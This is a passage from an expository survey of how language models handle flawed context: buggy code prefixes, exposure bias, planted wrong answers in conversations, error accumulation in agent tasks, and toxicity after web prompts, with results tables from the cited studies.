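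A tool can still guess where a bug might be. Most programmers would suspect "-=" here because the variable is called "balance" and the description mentions deposits, but the minus sign may be deliberate.

Some unfinished code already produces an error when run. The system in *Executing as You Generate* (2026) runs a program while the model is still writing it and stops at the first error. The model then continues from the interrupted code and the error message. On three collections of data-processing tasks, this resolved 2.1 to 44.3 percentage points more errors than repairing the complete program. The researchers suggest that seeing a complete program makes the model more likely to keep its original, faulty logic. The method would not catch a mistaken "-=", which runs without an error message.

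### Artificial bugs and real ones

Dinh and colleagues built two collections of Python prefixes. The first, buggy-HumanEval, is based on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems with handwritten solutions and tests. They replaced operators in the solutions with their opposites, such as "+" with "−" or "<" with ">=", and kept the altered programs that failed at least one test. They then cut each program at every line from the altered one onwards, except the last. This gave 1,896 prefixes from 107 problems, each paired with the same prefix without the bug. One problem supplied 180 prefixes and many supplied only one, so the researchers averaged the scores within each problem before averaging across problems.

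The second collection, buggy-FixEval, uses bugs that people made in programming contests. When a contestant submitted a program that failed and later one that passed, the researchers took the first half of each. They required the halves to differ by fewer than 20 characters, which makes it likely that the contestant was fixing a bug rather than rewriting the program. In one example, the task was to form plurals by adding "es" to words that end in "s" and "s" to all others. The contestant stored the word in a variable called s, then compared its last letter with that variable instead of the letter "s".

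The researchers inspected 492 such pairs and kept 292. They excluded 141 because the faulty half contained no branches, loops or output, so a model could have ignored it. Excluding them makes buggy-FixEval harder than an ordinary set of drafts, so its scores probably overstate how much a typical bug in a contest program lowers a model's performance.

### One wrong operator

The models were CodeGen and InCoder, two families of open coding models from 2022. For each prefix, Dinh and colleagues sampled 100 programs and calculated pass@1, the chance that one sampled program passes all its tests. These are the scores, in percent, for two sizes of CodeGen, with 2 billion and 16 billion parameters:

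| Method | buggy-HumanEval, 2B | buggy-HumanEval, 16B | buggy-FixEval, 2B | buggy-FixEval, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the clean prefix | 54.9 | 68.9 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Complete the buggy prefix | 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Remove the partial code, then complete | 9.3 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 17.6 |
| Rewrite a suspicious line, then complete | 24.9 | 24.3 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| Complete, then repair the whole program | 23.6 | 24.1 | 4.7 | 7.7 |

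A single wrong operator in the partial code lowered CodeGen-2B's score from 54.9% to 3.1%. The model scored 9.3% when it had no partial code and worked mainly from the task description, so buggy code was worse than none. The larger model scored higher but also lost 94% of its score on the artificial bugs. Bugs on or near the last line of the partial code did less damage than earlier ones.

CodeGen-2B usually failed on buggy-HumanEval because it did not react to the bug. In 90% of cases, its most common ending was the same after the buggy prefix as after the clean one. When the endings it wrote after buggy prefixes were attached to the clean prefixes, the resulting programs passed 40.8% of the time, compared with 54.9% for endings written after clean prefixes.

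CodeGen-2B lost about a quarter of its score by the clean-prefix standard, but nearly all of it when the finished program had to work. This result also differs from the mode switch in the artificial grammars, where errors in the prefix led to more errors in the continuation. Here the model mostly wrote code that would have been correct without the bug.

The same experiment gave a different result for the contest programs, where replacing the buggy prefix with the clean one raised the score only from 4.3% to 4.6%. If these bugs had not affected CodeGen-2B's completions, many more of the programs should have passed. The real bugs may have led it to write a different ending, or the two prefixes may have differed in ways that made the endings incompatible, such as in their variable names.

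In the remaining cases, the model's ending changed but the program still failed. After "balance -= op", CodeGen-2B wrote a different ending than usual, but the finished function still reported an overdraft after deposits of 1 and 2. Another version of the function kept the "+=" but changed the check from "balance < 0" to "balance >= 0". The model added a branch that subtracted the amount again, which was also wrong.

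In that second case, a short correct ending could move on to the next transaction when the balance is zero or more, and return True otherwise. CodeGen-2B wrote this kind of solution for a different problem, where "!=" had become "==" in a check for whether two items were the same. It added "continue" to skip identical items and then compared the rest correctly.

### When the tool can only append

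A person who noticed the wrong operator would correct it by changing one character. The test did not let CodeGen edit the buggy prefix, and this restriction may explain part of its sharp drop in performance.

Some prefixes are impossible to complete correctly. In 25 of the 292 contest pairs (9%), the buggy prefix already prints a wrong answer for some input, and later code cannot undo that output. These pairs are too few to explain the fall from 37.8% to 4.3%.

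Most of the other prefixes have at least one correct ending, although it may be strange. In the plural task, the faulty condition is true for every word of two or more letters, so a model could make the proper check inside it and handle one-letter words separately. In buggy-HumanEval, a model could end the faulty function without making it work and define it again below, because Python uses the later definition. Dinh and colleagues mention this workaround but note that it departs drastically from common code.

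A low score therefore shows that the model rarely finds a workaround. It is much weaker evidence that the model could not fix the bug if it were able to edit the line.

### Repair before or after completion

The last three rows of the table show results for methods that can do more than append to the partial code. The simplest method deletes that code, which removes the bug but also anything useful the code contained.

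The software must find the faulty line before it can rewrite it and complete the code. For each token in the prefix, it subtracts the probability a model gave that token from the probability of the model's most likely token. In one example, the prefix contains "==", which has a probability of 0.01, while the most likely token is "!=" at 0.95, so the difference of 0.94 makes the line suspicious. InCoder-6B, a model that can fill gaps in code, then rewrites the line with the largest difference. The method found the right line about 82% of the time for artificial bugs and 53% for real ones.

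Finding the line was only part of the difficulty. Telling the software which line contained the artificial bug raised CodeGen-2B's score from 24.9% to 29.6%, still far below the 54.9% the model reached with clean prefixes. The replacement line may also be wrong or may not suit the rest of the program.

The third method lets the model finish the program and then applies RealiT, a model that repairs wrong operators, misused variables and wrong constants. This avoids having to judge unfinished code. The method worked about as well as rewriting the code before completion on buggy-HumanEval, whose bugs are all wrong operators, but it hardly helped CodeGen-2B with real bugs. For those, removing the unfinished code worked best.

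Repair can also damage correct code. For CodeGen-2B on buggy-HumanEval, rewriting first lowered the score for clean prefixes from 54.9% to 49.6%, and repairing afterwards lowered it to 27.7%. By these figures, rewriting first raises the average score only if more than about 20% of prefixes contain a bug, and repairing afterwards only if more than about 57% do. Completion tools therefore need some way to avoid changing correct code. On buggy-FixEval, Dinh and colleagues found that lowering the threshold for treating code as suspect from 0.9 to 0.3 reduced the score for clean prefixes from 37.0% to 14.6% without improving the score for buggy ones.

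### Places where programmers went wrong

Two later studies give the model code that ends just before a known bug and have it write the next line. Neither study adds bugs to that code, so both test whether the model makes the same mistake as the original programmer, rather than how it responds to a mistake already in the code.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested language models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects and their fixes. In one case, a program was meant to compare two shapes, p1 and p2, but the original programmer used p1 twice, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. The researchers measured how similar the text of each model's line was to the buggy and fixed versions, but did not run the code.

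Seven models each wrote an average of 151 lines closer or identical to the fix and 149 closer or identical to the bug. The remaining lines resembled neither. A bug and its fix often differ by only a few characters, so a line that differs from both for an unrelated reason may be closer to one largely by chance. Exact matches are therefore more informative than this near tie, and the seven models together produced 495 exact fixes and 415 exact bugs. Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the buggy lines repeated the old bug exactly, but their counts give about 40%.

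The models also did worse at these places than at ordinary lines with a similar structure. GPT-4's line matched the correct one exactly in 12.3% of cases, compared with 29.9% for ordinary lines. These places may simply be harder, since programmers had already made mistakes there.

Memorization of the training data probably explains some of the exact copies. GPT-4o exactly reproduced 27.8% of the old bugs and 27.7% of their fixes. On a newer collection of contest programs, which the researchers thought less likely to be in the training data, it exactly reproduced 6.2% of the bugs and 11.2% of the fixes. But the newer programs are also a different kind of code, so age may not explain the whole difference.

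Generating several lines and choosing the one most similar to the others did not help much. About half of the chosen lines that resembled either the bug or the fix were still closer to the bug. As in the chess experiments described earlier, voting removes only mistakes that vary between samples or models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had similar difficulty, writing the exact fix 76 times and the exact bug 65 times.

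### Training data and the probability of a bug

*Model See, Model Do* examines the role of training data more directly, using 16,899 pairs of buggy and fixed Java statements and open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The researchers checked whether each version appeared in Stack v2, a large collection of public code that all the models were trained on. For 67% of the pairs, neither version appeared. Both versions appeared for 13%, only the fix for 14%, and only the bug for 7%.

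Each model received the code before the statement and generated five continuations at a temperature of 0.8. The models wrote the exact bug more often than the exact fix in all four groups. The difference was largest when only the bug was in the training data. Having only the fix in the training data helped little. The three sizes of StarCoder2 behaved similarly.

The same models seemed to favour the fix when judged by the least likely token in each version. In 68% to 79% of pairs, that token had a higher probability in the fix than in the bug. Results on other measures depended on which version was in the training data. By average token probability, StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix in 60% of pairs when the data contained only the fix, but favoured the bug in 62% when it contained only the bug.

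The researchers conclude that the models have learned that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug. The lowest token probability does not establish this, because the chance of sampling a piece of code is roughly the product of all its token probabilities. Suppose a bug has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and its fix has three with 0.3 each. The fix's lowest probability is higher, at 0.3 compared with 0.1, but the chance of writing the whole bug is 8.1% and the chance of writing the whole fix is 2.7%. A model can therefore write the bug three times as often as a fix that scores higher on this measure, without any conflict between what it has learned and what it produces.

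The way the collection was made also favored the buggy statements. Programmers wrote them, and they lasted an average of 6,169 commits (saved changes to the project) before someone fixed them, so they must have looked fairly natural to the people who read them.

### Tools that edit as well as append

Completion tools can now suggest changes away from the cursor. In February 2025, the VS Code blog introduced "next edit suggestions", the feature behind Copilot's suggested repairs (VS Code, 2025). *Next Edit Prediction* (Lyu, 2025) describes the general task as using a programmer's recent changes to predict where the next change should go and what it should be. Such a tool could change "-=" back to "+=".

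A system that can edit code may still extend a mistake if it tries completion first. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft, gives an example in which a programmer has typed "Fa". Copilot's older system, which always consulted its completion model first, completed this to "FastingPenguin". The new system uses one model for both completion and editing, and replaces "Fa" with "Fish".

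Microsoft's developers also had to deal with unwanted changes to good code. In 45% of the examples in the first stage of training, the right response was to make no edit. In a trial, users dismissed about 10% fewer suggestions from the new system than from its predecessor, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of measures.

The new model correctly filled in 82.3% of the multi-line gaps in an extended version of HumanEval. The code around those gaps was correct, so the figure corresponds to the clean-prefix score in the earlier test. None of the five benchmarks in the report tests the model on both clean code and the same code with a planted bug.

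Studies of other editing tasks show that models often leave bugs in place even when they could change them. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) asked four models to adapt code to a new setting where parts of the code were wrong. In nearly 60% of the sampled failures, the model had copied the buggy code unchanged. The overall rate of copying is unknown because the sample included only failures.

Models also often make mistakes when editing code with clear instructions. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) tested 40 models on changes that real users had requested, and only Claude Sonnet 4 made more than 60% of them correctly on the first attempt. Highlighting the relevant code helped five of the seven models in a further test. Those models are now more than a year old, but Sun and colleagues found a related problem in coding agents they tested in 2026. These agents were also free to edit, yet they wrote less safe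 code when similar code in the project was unsafe.

No one seems to have published a rerun of buggy-HumanEval or buggy-FixEval on current models, so it is unknown whether their performance would drop as sharply as that of earlier models. A fall to 3% seems unlikely for a current model that can edit, because it could discard the draft and start again. Current models solve nearly all HumanEval problems from the description alone, whereas CodeGen-16B solved only a fifth of the harder ones in this test. Current models might still do badly if they had to keep every line, or if the draft were the only description of the task. A rerun would need to test appending and editing separately, and to include clean drafts to count unnecessary corrections.

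## The model's own mistakes as context

In the tests of unfinished code, programmers or researchers wrote the faulty lines. A prefix can also contain the model's own mistakes. Researchers worried about this problem, which they called exposure bias, well before chat assistants existed.

### The argument for exposure bias

The argument has three steps:

1. In training, a language model only continues text that people wrote.
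2. When it generates text, it continues its own, which differs from human text at least slightly.
3. It should therefore predict less well from its own text. Each poor choice makes the prefix less like the training data, so errors should accumulate as the text grows.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the argument to a 2015 paper by Bengio and colleagues, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still uses it to explain why long outputs go wrong. The first two steps describe pretraining fairly accurately, although recent training data also contains some text from other models. The third step is a prediction, and whether it holds depends on how much the model's text differs from human text and how well the model handles the differences.

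The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a related argument that is now better known. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the chance that n tokens are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500. This argument holds the error rate constant, so it doesn't need exposure bias, which would make the rate rise as the text gets longer. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. *Beyond Exponential Decay* points out that the formula fits poorly when a model can look back over what it has written.

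### A test with the model's own prefixes

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the prediction directly. If a model's own text harms its writing, the writing should improve when human text replaces it in the prefix. They measured this with a ratio:

quality after human-written prefixes ÷ quality after the model's own prefixes

A ratio above 1 means the model's own prefixes did some harm. If errors accumulate, the ratio should also grow with the length of the prefix.

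The experiment used a model trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. Each trial began with 20 tokens from an article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens from either the same article or the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens. The main measure of quality was BLEU, which counts how many of the model's short word sequences also occur in real text.

The BLEU ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, and no other measure exceeded 1.008, so the model did at most 1% worse after its own prefixes than after human ones. One measure of variety rose from 1.002 to 1.008 as the prefixes got longer, but the others showed no trend. Human raters also found little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the writing's quality only 0.02 to 0.04 points higher after human prefixes. They rated its consistency with the prefix about 0.12 points higher, but the model's prefixes were at a disadvantage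 here because they made less sense to begin with.

The test could detect harm from bad prefixes. Replacing 30% of the prefix tokens with random ones made the writing about 10% worse, and shuffling the prefix's words made it 6% to 10% worse. A second measure, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the true ones, was much more sensitive. The true probabilities of English are unknown, so He and colleagues used one model as the source of all the text and trained a smaller model to imitate it. The smaller model's error was only 1% to 3% larger after its own prefixes than after the source's, but nearly 90% larger after shuffled ones.

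They also let the model write for a while after a shuffled prefix before they measured quality. The longer it wrote, the smaller the loss in quality became. They call this self-recovery, and it is the opposite of what exposure bias predicts. Even after a prefix of entirely random words, the model soon wrote recognisable sentences. In one example, it wrote that a politician "had died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot".

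### Why the effect might be small

He and colleagues also give theoretical reasons to expect a small effect. The training loss summed over a text equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text. Training on human prefixes therefore also fits the probabilities of complete texts, and the model samples from these probabilities when it writes.

The effect can be large only if a model writes too much of the text that it continues badly, as a toy language shows. Every text has two letters, each equally likely to be A or B. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time, and its probabilities for the second letter are off by 0.4 after A but exact after B. Its average error is 0.2 after real first letters and 0.36 after its own, which is 1.8 times as large. But training is unlikely to produce such a model. A model that predicts better after B has probably seen B more often, so it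 should also write B more often.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*. They argued that the loss penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to text people write, but only lightly for giving some probability to text nobody writes, so the model's own text can become unlike its training data. In their tests of small models on news sentences, completions got worse as the prefix got longer, especially for sentences outside the training data. But people had written all of these prefixes, so, as He and colleagues object, the test measures how well a model handles new text rather than its own.

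The ratio can also be misleading, because a model that ignored its prefix and picked words at random would score exactly 1, since the prefix would not affect its output. Researchers still measure exposure bias in small models that learn to imitate larger ones. *DistillLens* (2026) adds up how much the small model's probabilities differ from the large model's as the small model writes, then subtracts the difference expected without exposure bias.

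### Planting wrong answers in a conversation

The Wikipedia experiment measured whether the text read like an encyclopedia, but not whether it was true. Later studies put wrong answers in a conversation and checked whether the model's next answer was right.

Nam and colleagues tested ten models in all. They gave three commercial ones 43 problems about the geometry of shapes. In one version, the conversation already contained the question twice, each time with the same wrong answer, which appeared to come from the model. In another, the user asked once and suggested the wrong answer. The planted answer was usually the model's own most common mistake. These are the percentages of right answers:

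| Model | Nothing planted | Wrong answer planted twice as the model's own | Wrong answer suggested by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

The paper's headline figure of a 38% drop in performance is the average relative drop for these three models, but GPT-4.1 lost more than 60% of its score, while Sonnet lost 6% after its own supposed mistakes. Part of Sonnet's advantage may come from the method. When a model always solved a problem, there was no common mistake to plant, so the researchers used a random number between 0 and 100, which is probably easier to reject.

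On programming problems, the average drop was about 40%, with a 36% drop after five copies of a wrong program and a 45% drop after a user's suggestion. The researchers chose 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try. Because these problems are harder for the model than average, the figure is a poor guide to ordinary programming tasks.

To see whether repetition makes things worse, Nam and colleagues planted the same wrong answer up to five times in multiple-choice tests. Three small open models had these average scores across six collections of questions:

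| Model | No mistakes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.2 | 24.2 | 21.8 | 18.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 52.3 | 49.3 |

The scores fall at every step, but the first mistake lowers them the most. Gemma's score drops 17 points after the first mistake and another 8.5 points over the next four.

The damage also depends on the questions. After five planted mistakes, Qwen3-4B still got 95% of school science questions right, down from 97%, but on graduate-level science questions it fell from 41% to 15%. These questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would score about 25%. The lower score suggests that the model was copying the planted answer. Other results confirm this. Across seven open models, 45% to 87% of wrong answers to the graduate-level questions matched the planted answer after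 two planted mistakes, and 75% to 99% did after ten. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

The models copied correct answers too. Planting them made the models settle on one option about as strongly as planting wrong answers did. In a separate test, Sonnet saw a correct but unusual program five times, and on three of five problems it then used the same approach in all 50 of its attempts.

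These conversations are rather artificial. The user asks the same question several times without comment and gets the same reply each time, so repeating the reply is a natural way to continue. In the multiple-choice tests, the planted mistakes were also random wrong options that the model might never have chosen. Nam and colleagues expect a model's real mistakes to have a stronger effect, because the model was already likely to make them.

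### A run of wrong answers to different questions

In a preregistered experiment, GPT-3.5 answered very easy questions, such as whether apples are red or blue. The conversation already contained zero to ten earlier questions, all with wrong answers that appeared to come from the model. Each question was new, so the model had no earlier answer to copy.

With most versions of the standing instructions, the model's error rate did not exceed 10% until the context contained at least three wrong answers. After that, each additional wrong answer raised the error rate by about 7 percentage points, to roughly 70% after ten. Random guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model was evidently continuing the pattern of wrong answers. The slow start is consistent with the earlier example of the careless author, in which a single error is weak evidence.

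The model's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions. When instructed to be as accurate as in its previous answers, the model was wrong more than 90% of the time after four wrong answers. Telling it that it was highly intelligent had no detectable effect.

This danger is called an incorrectness cascade, in which wrong answers lead to more wrong answers until the model gives nothing else. The experiment shows that wrong answers in the conversation make further wrong answers more likely. It didn't keep the model's new answers in the conversation, so it can't show whether a single mistake would grow into a cascade or the model would return to answering correctly.

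### Self-conditioning in long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied a task in which a model works from its own earlier results. The model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models did the first step almost perfectly. But even Qwen3-32B, the best in the main test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

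The models also became less accurate at individual turns as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a single early mistake couldn't explain the decline. The decline could have come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

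Both causes mattered. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 even when all the earlier answers were right. Three very large models, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect with a correct history, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy, but it still fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Like the Codex researchers, they suggest that greater size doesn't prevent it because larger models are better at producing whatever is most likely to come next.

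Versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their further training rewarded right answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the earlier reasoning from the context, so the model started each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. They could do without them because the context still contained all the words the user had named, which the models could add up again. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

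Reasoning doesn't protect models in every setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, lost 27 points on Nam and colleagues' geometry test after two planted mistakes.

### Mistakes in real conversations

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues let the models make their own mistakes. They split each of 600 complete requests into pieces. For example, a simulated user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he needs 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

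All 15 models scored lower when the pieces came one at a time, by 39% on average. When the pieces all came in one message, the models reached 95% of their original scores, so the wording of the pieces accounts for little of the drop. The scores of two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the others'. The models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those first answers when the missing facts arrived.

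This result mixes the effect of the model's own mistakes with the effect of incomplete requests, which a model may misunderstand even if it has made no mistakes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to such misunderstandings between user and model rather than to a loss of ability.

One of Laban and colleagues' additional tests helps to separate the two. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated all the pieces in one message and the model got a last attempt. GPT-4o then solved 76.6% of the tasks, up from 59.1% without the repetition, but it solved 90.9% when it received only that information. Nothing was missing at the last attempt, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation. The model's own wrong answers probably caused some of that loss, although the conversation's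 extra length and the user's fragments may also have contributed.

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even leading models still do worse when a request arrives in pieces.

### Fluent text and correct answers

He et al. found that a model's writing recovers from a bad prefix, but the later studies found that its answers get worse as mistakes accumulate. Both findings can be true because the Wikipedia experiment used random or shuffled words as the prefix and measured whether the next 20 tokens looked like real text, while the later experiments used well-formed wrong answers and measured whether the next answer was right.

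A likely explanation is that nonsense gives a model little to continue, so it soon returns to fluent prose. A plausible wrong answer is otherwise good text, so the model can easily repeat it or build on it, which would make what it writes next less accurate. This is an inference, since no study seems to have compared the two kinds of error directly.

Some of the evidence fits it. The sentence about cancer of the left foot is fluent but absurd, and the absurdity would hardly affect its BLEU score. In the earlier test with pseudo-words, GPT-4.1 kept its average accuracy on exam questions, although many single answers changed. Two planted wrong answers, however, lowered its geometry score by 29 points. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. The age and type of the models could also explain part of the contrast, because He and colleagues used a small base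 model and most of the later studies used chat assistants.

An experiment could settle this by having one current model write short biographies of people whose lives are well documented. Each biography would start from one of four prefixes:

- a correct one
- one with some of its words shuffled
- one with a similar number of words changed to create plausible false facts
- one with false facts that the model had written itself in an earlier attempt

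Graders would then check the grammar and facts of each new sentence, setting aside errors that follow logically from the first one, such as a wrong age after a wrong year of birth. If the inference is right, the grammar will soon be normal after all four prefixes, but new factual errors will remain more common after the false facts. If shuffled words cause just as many factual errors for just as long, the type of damage doesn't matter, and the studies disagree only because they measured different things. Comparing the last two prefixes would show whether a model's own mistakes are worse than planted ones.

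### Consequences for long agent tasks

An agent's context consists largely of its own actions and their results, so it should be especially prone to self-conditioning. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can repair its mistakes. If a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of success depends only on how often the agent goes wrong after a clean history. Small improvements in accuracy then help a lot. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one response with at least 80% accuracy, which implies about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps.

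In most tasks, an agent can correct its mistakes, for example by editing a file again or rerunning a test. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once it has gone wrong, a 20% chance of getting back on track at each step. In the long run, it spends about 5% of its steps off track (0.01 ÷ 0.21). If the mistakes in its context reduce the chance of recovery to 2%, it spends a third of its steps off track (0.01 ÷ 0.03), even though its chance of going wrong is still 1%.

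Agents make many mistakes that they fail to repair. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found errors in 79% of them on one benchmark and 96% on another, with only limited recovery. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The 20% to 48% range is a rough estimate and doesn't measure how often agents recovered in successful runs.

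*The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports a link between errors in the context and task failure for several agents, including advanced commercial ones. This link doesn't prove that the errors in the context are to blame, because difficult tasks cause more errors and more failures. To test the effect of the history itself, the paper restarts agents from the same state of the environment, with the same number of actions left. Using the same state matters because a failed action can leave behind a damaged file as well as a bad example in the context.

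Mistakes that produce no error message may be the most dangerous. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave a filter out of a database query or choose the wrong column early on, then treat the result as correct. Their later steps can be consistent and still be wrong. The agents tend to fix the latest symptom instead of checking their original assumption.

One remedy is to remove old text from the context. In the running-total task, Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when the software kept only the most recent turns. This worked because the task needs only the latest total. An agent that lost the user's first instruction would do worse. A more selective method is to keep the user's messages and shorten the model's. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often made no difference to the quality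 of its next reply. It also found cases where errors in the full replies had spread from turn to turn.

Asking the model to check its earlier work was less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each step, Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

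Starting a new session removes old mistakes from the context, unless the agent has carried them over in saved notes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) finds that when agents draw general lessons from their past runs, those lessons can repeat old errors. A later run then receives the mistake as a rule, without the record of the earlier run that might have shown it to be wrong.

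## Toxic text as context

A toxic prefix may contain no mistakes, so a model can match it well by writing more abuse. To find out how often this happens, researchers need many toxic prefixes and an automatic way to judge what models write after them.

### Half-sentences from the web

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took their openings from a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored sentences from these pages with the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

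Toxic sentences are fairly rare on the web, so the researchers took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in two and scored the halves separately. The first half, about 12 tokens long, became the prompt, or prefix. They called a prompt toxic if it scored at least 0.5, which gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

With this method, more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must come from sentences that were toxic as a whole, because half of the full sentences scored at least 0.5 for toxicity but fewer than 22,000 of their first halves did. A non-toxic prompt in this collection is much more likely to lead up to abuse than the opening of an ordinary email.

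### The worst of 25 continuations

For each prompt, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The software picks each token at random from the most likely ones, which together hold 90% of the probability. Perspective then scores each continuation without its prompt. If there are N prompts and t(p, i) is the score of continuation i of prompt p, the two measures are:

- expected maximum toxicity = (1 ÷ N) × Σₚ maxᵢ t(p, i)
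- toxicity probability = (number of prompts for which maxᵢ t(p, i) ≥ 0.5) ÷ N

Suppose a model writes four continuations for each of two prompts, with these scores:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Prompt B | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The expected maximum toxicity is 0.37, the average of 0.62 and 0.12, and the toxicity probability is 50%. If the tester had stopped after the first continuation, the same model would have scored 0.045 and 0%.

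Extra samples can only raise these measures. If every continuation has a chance q of scoring at least 0.5, the chance that at least one of k continuations does so is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. In a replication with GPT-2, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) sampled one continuation for each non-toxic prompt, and about 4.2% scored at least 0.5. With q at 4.2%, the formula gives 19% for five samples, 35% for ten and 66% for 25.

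Gehman and colleagues measured 48% for GPT-2 with 25 samples. This is lower than the 66% from the formula, probably because toxic continuations cluster on certain prompts, while the formula assumes that all prompts carry the same risk. Most of the difference between 4.2% and 48% still comes from the number of samples. The 4.2% figure is closer to the risk for a person who sees one suggestion, while the 48% figure is more useful to a company that shows millions of suggestions and wants to know which prompts could produce abuse. Some tests also report the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that are toxic, which does not grow with the number of samples.

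### Results from 2020

Gehman and colleagues tested GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, a model that takes a label for the kind of text it should write. They ran CTRL once with a label for web text and once with a label for Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts (%) | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts (%) |
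|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90 | 60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88 | 48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87 | 50 |
| CTRL, web | 0.73 | 0.52 | 85 | 50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82 | 44 |

Harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation about half the time. GPT-3 had over a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2 but did no better.

GPT-2's chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples was 33% with no prompt, 48% after non-toxic prompts and 88% after toxic ones. Compared with no prompt, toxic prompts clearly did harm. The figures also suggest that GPT-2 was matching its context, since it could write inoffensive text but did so less reliably after toxic prompts. Most continuations could still have been non-toxic, because a chance of about 8% per continuation would produce the 88% figure if every toxic prompt carried the same risk. The true average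 must be higher because the risk varies between prompts.

The Wikipedia label made CTRL much less toxic than the other models when there was no prompt. A prompt of a dozen tokens largely cancelled this effect, leaving CTRL nearly as toxic as the others.

For 1,225 prompts, every one of these models wrote at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". After an opening quotation mark, the model has to continue someone else's words, which may well be rude.

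### Newer measurements

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test on seven open models:

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts (%) | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom 7B | 0.81 | 0.09 | 95.6 | 10.3 |
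| Gemma 7B | 0.84 | 0.35 | 98.4 | 20.9 |
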